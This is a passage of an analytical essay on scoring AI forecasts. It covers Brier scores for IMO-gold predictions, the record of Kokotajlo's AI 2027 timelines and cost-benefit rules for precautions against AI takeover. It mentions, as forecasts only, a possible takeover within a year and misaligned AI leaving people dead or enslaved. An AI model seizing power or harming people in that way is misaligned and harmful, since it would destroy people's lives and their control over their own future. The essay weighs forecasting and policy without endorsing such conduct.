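By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. One was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). OpenAI's model took two exams of four and a half hours each, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The superforecasters had put the chance of a gold by then at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

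The *Brier score* measures how bad a forecast like this was by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. The superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% to an event that happened, so their score was (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

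Yudkowsky and Christiano had also recorded forecasts, after a 2021 exchange in which they looked for something to bet on. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the 2025 olympiad would be able to win gold, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

| Forecaster | Chance given to a gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
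| Yudkowsky | 16% or more | 0.71 or less |
| Somebody who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Despite the last row, a forecaster can do better than always saying 50%. If she gives 2.3% to each of 43 events and one of them happens, her average score is about 0.02, which is excellent. A single bad score may be the one miss she should expect. The superforecasters' error looks more serious because they also underestimated AI on three other tests. Across all four, they gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. But the four results aren't independent, because faster overall progress in AI would have raised them all.

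Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result should at least double a judge's odds that Yudkowsky was the better guide to this kind of question. Christiano had agreed to that beforehand. If no AI had won, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1, because both thought failure more likely than success.

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky handled the forecast better than most people in this debate. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano stated the predictions publicly and explained in advance how he would change his mind. If an AI won gold at the International Math Olympiad, he would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. The terms still caused confusion, and Christiano later had to explain, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold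 on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had given an earlier figure of under 4% before looking at the problems and the medal thresholds.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Supporters of the takeover forecast more often cite Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. He correctly predicted training runs costing a hundred million dollars and American export controls on AI chips. Williams, who is sceptical of the takeover forecast, cites a later evaluation and says the story has proved surprisingly accurate.

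This is a real success, but nobody can give it a Brier score, because a story doesn't attach a probability to each event. Whoever grades it has to decide which sentences count and how closely they must match what happened. Many people also write stories about the future, and readers remember the ones that come true. Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's collaborators, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time".

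Kokotajlo's second scenario, *AI 2027*, contained more numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by the end of 2025 the quantities they could measure had changed at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change they expected to take eight months would take about twelve. By July 2026 their preliminary figure had risen to 75%. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. Forecasters may grade themselves generously, but these two reported that they had predicted faster progress than occurred.

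### From capabilities to takeover

These records all concern what AI can do. A takeover also depends on what AI would try to do and whether people could stop it, so anyone judging a takeover forecast has to ask how much the forecaster's record on capabilities should raise their trust in it.

Takeover requires somebody to build superintelligence, so people who expected little from AI may have given it a low chance for that reason. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Anyone who thinks the superforecasters expected AI to progress too slowly should therefore raise their figure, but only to around 1%, which is still well below the experts' figure. The remaining gap comes from different views of what powerful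 AI would do, and a mathematics medal is hardly evidence about that.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions directly with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlation was close to zero, which suggests that good short-range forecasters are about as worried as bad ones. The test is weak, though, because many of the questions were about subjects other than AI, such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. Doing well on such questions mostly required not expecting too much to happen, which is poor practice for judging whether something unprecedented will happen.

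Experts can also be too optimistic about progress in their own field. In the same tournament, climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The AI experts' better forecasts about AI may reflect knowledge, or a habit of expecting fast progress that happened to be right this time.

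A judge can split her estimate so that the forecasters' record counts only towards the part it supports. Suppose she gives superintelligence a 50% chance this century, and takeover a 10% chance if it arrives, for a total of 5%. If she raises the first figure to 70% because of the forecasters' record, the total becomes 7%. To reach 35%, she would also have to raise the second figure to 50%, and for that she would need evidence about AI's goals and people's defences.

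### How much of *AI 2027* is intuition

In December 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters added a note to Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), *Timelines Forecast*, saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain. They believed this was unavoidable because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. *AI 2027* had come with charts, simulations and computer code, and many readers took it for a calculation.

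The method combined a measured trend with guesses. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Lifland and Jurkovic extended that trend to the length at which an AI could do all the coding at a leading company, but they had to guess that length. Lifland's middle guess was ten years, within a range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's was about six weeks. They also had to guess how long AI would take to get from projects with clear tests of success to ones with only a vague description. Lifland guessed six months, Jurkovic three, and a group of professional forecasters about eighteen. A mistake in the code also made one of the model's dates about nine months too early.

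AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defends using a model even though only some of the inputs come from data. It argues that writing the guesses down lets readers see them and substitute their own. It also argues that anyone who weighs many arguments about AI has to use judgment somewhere, and that judgment improves with knowledge. This is reasonable, because a person who says "it just feels far off" is also relying on guesses, but hasn't stated them so that others can examine them.

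Critics object that intuition can't make up for missing evidence. One questioned the guess that AI would move easily from well-defined tasks to vague ones. The critic argued that the whole forecast fails if that step takes twenty years of research, and that nobody has shown that people can predict when a scientific breakthrough will come. The same critic thought *AI 2027* hadn't made its reliance on judgment prominent enough, and was right, since the note about it came eight months after publication. But the critic also gave human-level AI well under a 0.05% chance of arriving within ten years, and agreed when asked that this was also a guess. If people can't predict when breakthroughs will come, the critic can't justify being that sure human-level AI is more than ten years away.

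The forecasters' own dates have moved a great deal. Their new model of December 2025 put the automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, mostly because they had improved the model. It clashed with Kokotajlo's own sense of where things were heading, but he mostly went with the model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 his middle estimate for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method based on task length had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knew what length would be enough, and they began using other measures as well.

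Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI that a company would rather have than the best human researchers in the world. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

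Their main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving on a combined test score 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

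That is a bad miss for the model, in the opposite direction from the earlier grading. It is also reason to take fast progress more seriously, though the size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's range for the 1.9 estimate was 1.5 to 2.8, or 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If the true figures were 1.5 and a 50% share, AI would be speeding up progress by only 25%. The public version of the report left out key evidence that growth in computing power didn't explain the change. Most of the tests had clear goals and checkable answers, so the result doesn't settle the older dispute about vague tasks.

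A judge should therefore treat any single date from these forecasters as the middle of a wide range. The forecasters gave these dates for AI's progress, not for a takeover.

Some people do forecast that the takeover itself could happen within a year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, long known for expecting gradual change, now sees a possible takeover within six to twelve months. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting damage within a year. These forecasts can be checked soon, but a year without disaster won't refute them. If a sceptic says 1% and Shlegeris says 20%, such a year favours the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of 99 to 80, or about 1.2.

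### Acting on a forecast without believing it

The superforecasters thought AI would almost certainly not cause extinction this century. Yet when the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of a hundred new researchers among efforts to prevent such disasters, they gave AI the largest share of both. They put nuclear weapons first only when asked, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on prevention yet. A plausible explanation is that they thought the world was spending too little on AI risk, even if the risk was small.

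People sometimes judge whether a forecast is true by how the forecasters act. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), a software writer points out that most people who expected a 10–50% chance of extinction next year would be frantic, while AI safety researchers discuss it in long, carefully qualified posts. This explains why the public doubts them, but their calm is rather weak evidence that they are insincere, since cancer doctors also discuss death calmly. It doesn't show whether the forecast is true, because a frantic forecaster could be just as wrong.

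Whether to take a precaution depends on four quantities. It is worth its cost if:

probability × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

Suppose a warehouse worth $1 million has a 2% chance of burning down this year, and sprinklers would halve that chance. The sprinklers are worth up to 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $10,000 a year. The owner can install them while being 98% sure that it won't burn down.

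People's estimates of AI takeover range from about 0.1% to 50% and beyond. If a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk, each estimate sets a limit on what it is worth:

| Estimate of takeover | Most the precaution is worth, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 5% |

Everyone in the table should support the precaution if it costs less than 0.01% of the loss, and nobody should if it costs more than 5%. They need to argue about the probability only when the cost is between those limits. Debaters can save a lot of time by asking what the proposal costs before asking how likely a takeover is.

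The other quantities are as hard to estimate as the probability. If a takeover killed all eight billion people, and each life were valued at $1 million, far less than American regulators use, the loss would be $8,000 trillion. Even someone who gives such a takeover a 0.1% chance should pay up to $800 billion to remove a tenth of the risk, since that lowers the chance of the loss by 0.01 percentage points. But nobody knows of a measure that would certainly remove that much. One that removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk would be worth $800 million. A takeover that left people alive but powerless would also be a great loss, but much harder to price.

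The probability in the rule also has to be the probability without the precaution. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on such forecasts, discussed next, explains why with asteroids. If everybody is sure that governments would deflect a large asteroid, the chance that it hits us is nearly zero, but that is no reason to cancel the mission to deflect it. With AI, it is less clear what counts as having no precaution, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, in order to sell them. Two people may both say 1%, one because she thinks AI is harmless and the other because he expects people to work very hard on safety, but they should disagree about funding that work.

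### Are the probabilities fit for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't use these probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they look at three ways a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic.

The forecaster can't point to past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, because no earlier event resembles losing control of a superintelligence. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal adds that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably yield a tiny estimate, but it would apply only to today's technology. Astronomers can use a theory to work out from small asteroids how often large ones should hit the Earth, but nobody has such a theory of AI. She could still ask people to trust her judgment, though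 Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

They also argue that a track record can't help with rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true chance of every event and report it, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet if both forecast events of every degree of likelihood, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which was better.

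The arithmetic is right, but the problem is smaller than it looks, because somebody could test the forecasters on rare events alone. If the cautious forecaster gave 1% to each of a thousand independent events and none happened, her own figures would put the chance of that at less than one in 20,000, and it would be obvious that she overestimates. But nobody can test whether skill with, say, plane crashes and earthquakes carries over to AI, so this objection depends on the lack of similar cases.

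Their argument about legitimacy, which doesn't depend on scoring forecasts, is that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials ban companies from releasing AI models openly, they owe those companies a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. This is a good reason to demand arguments along with numbers. It less clearly favours leaving companies alone, since a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

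*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replies that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who repeatedly predicts AI progress correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test results and economic effects, but they object to applying it to forecasts of extinction.

One of their readers found a larger gap. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these forecasts unreliable, but they make one themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. In terms of the rule, Narayanan and Kapoor are claiming that the share of risk removed by restrictions is negative. If they're right,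 no probability of takeover would justify the restrictions, but they need to argue for that claim as much as their opponents do for theirs.

The policies they prefer avoid much of the dispute. If cleaner indoor air saves more by reducing ordinary illness than it costs, a government should pay for it whether the chance of an AI takeover using an engineered plague is 10% or zero, and any protection against AI comes at no extra cost. The forecast matters only for the part of a precaution's cost that its everyday benefits don't cover.

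*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) develops this into a wider position. The researchers sort views of AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the slow human and organisational change that stands in the way. They think too few people do both. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, though in their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They want a broad set of defences, and call the most neglected of these resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover.

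That position is easier to defend than a flat denial of the danger, but timing is a problem. Resilient hospitals, power grids and governments take years to build, and Kapoor and colleagues stress how slowly institutions change. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, most of this work will finish too late. They therefore want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they and their colleagues had already rejected the idea that governments can set some risks aside as speculative.

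A pause is the hardest policy to judge without estimating the probability of takeover. Suppose the harm from a pause, in delayed medicines and lost growth, would be 1% of the loss from a takeover. If the pause removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile only to someone who gave takeover at least a 10% chance. If it removed half, a 2% chance would be enough. The superforecasters and MIRI would disagree about the pause in either case, and discussing resilience won't settle their disagreement.

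### Allowing for being wrong

If Williams is right that sceptics must allow for being wrong, a sceptic can't simply enter her own estimate into the rule. Suppose her arguments lead her to put the chance of takeover at 0.1%, but she gives a 10% chance that her whole approach is mistaken and the other side's figure of 20% is correct. The estimate she enters should then be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, which is about twenty times her original figure.

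Believers have to make the same adjustment. Someone whose arguments lead to a 90% chance of takeover, but who gives a 30% chance that a sceptic's 1% is right, should say about 63%. The change is smaller in proportion than a sceptic's, but it matters to anyone comparing a worldwide ban with less drastic measures.

This method is easy to abuse, because whoever gives the highest probability has the most influence on the result. A street preacher who is certain that the world will end on Friday shouldn't get a 10% weight in anyone's estimate. People should get weight only if their arguments have survived criticism or they have been right about related things. By that standard, the worried side has earned some weight on how fast AI will improve, and less on what happens afterwards. The sceptic should also check that her 0.1% didn't already include her doubts about her own judgement, or she will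 count them twice.

A related worry is that tiny chances of vast losses could justify anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Some people who worry about AI count everyone who might ever live, including simulated people, among the losses from extinction. With a loss that large, almost any probability above zero would make AI everyone's first priority. The same reasoning would give equal priority to any other disaster that was as likely to end humanity, so it couldn't help people choose between them.

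One remedy is to count only people alive today. With the $8,000 trillion loss from before, removing a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction completely is worth at most $8,000, which is too little to justify a worldwide ban. At one in a million, a precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth up to $800 million, and at one in a thousand, up to $800 billion. Many people also care about future generations and may reasonably want to spend more. But if a campaigner's proposal is worth its cost only when she counts trillions of unborn people, she should tell her audience so, because many of them will accept her probability and still reject that way of counting.
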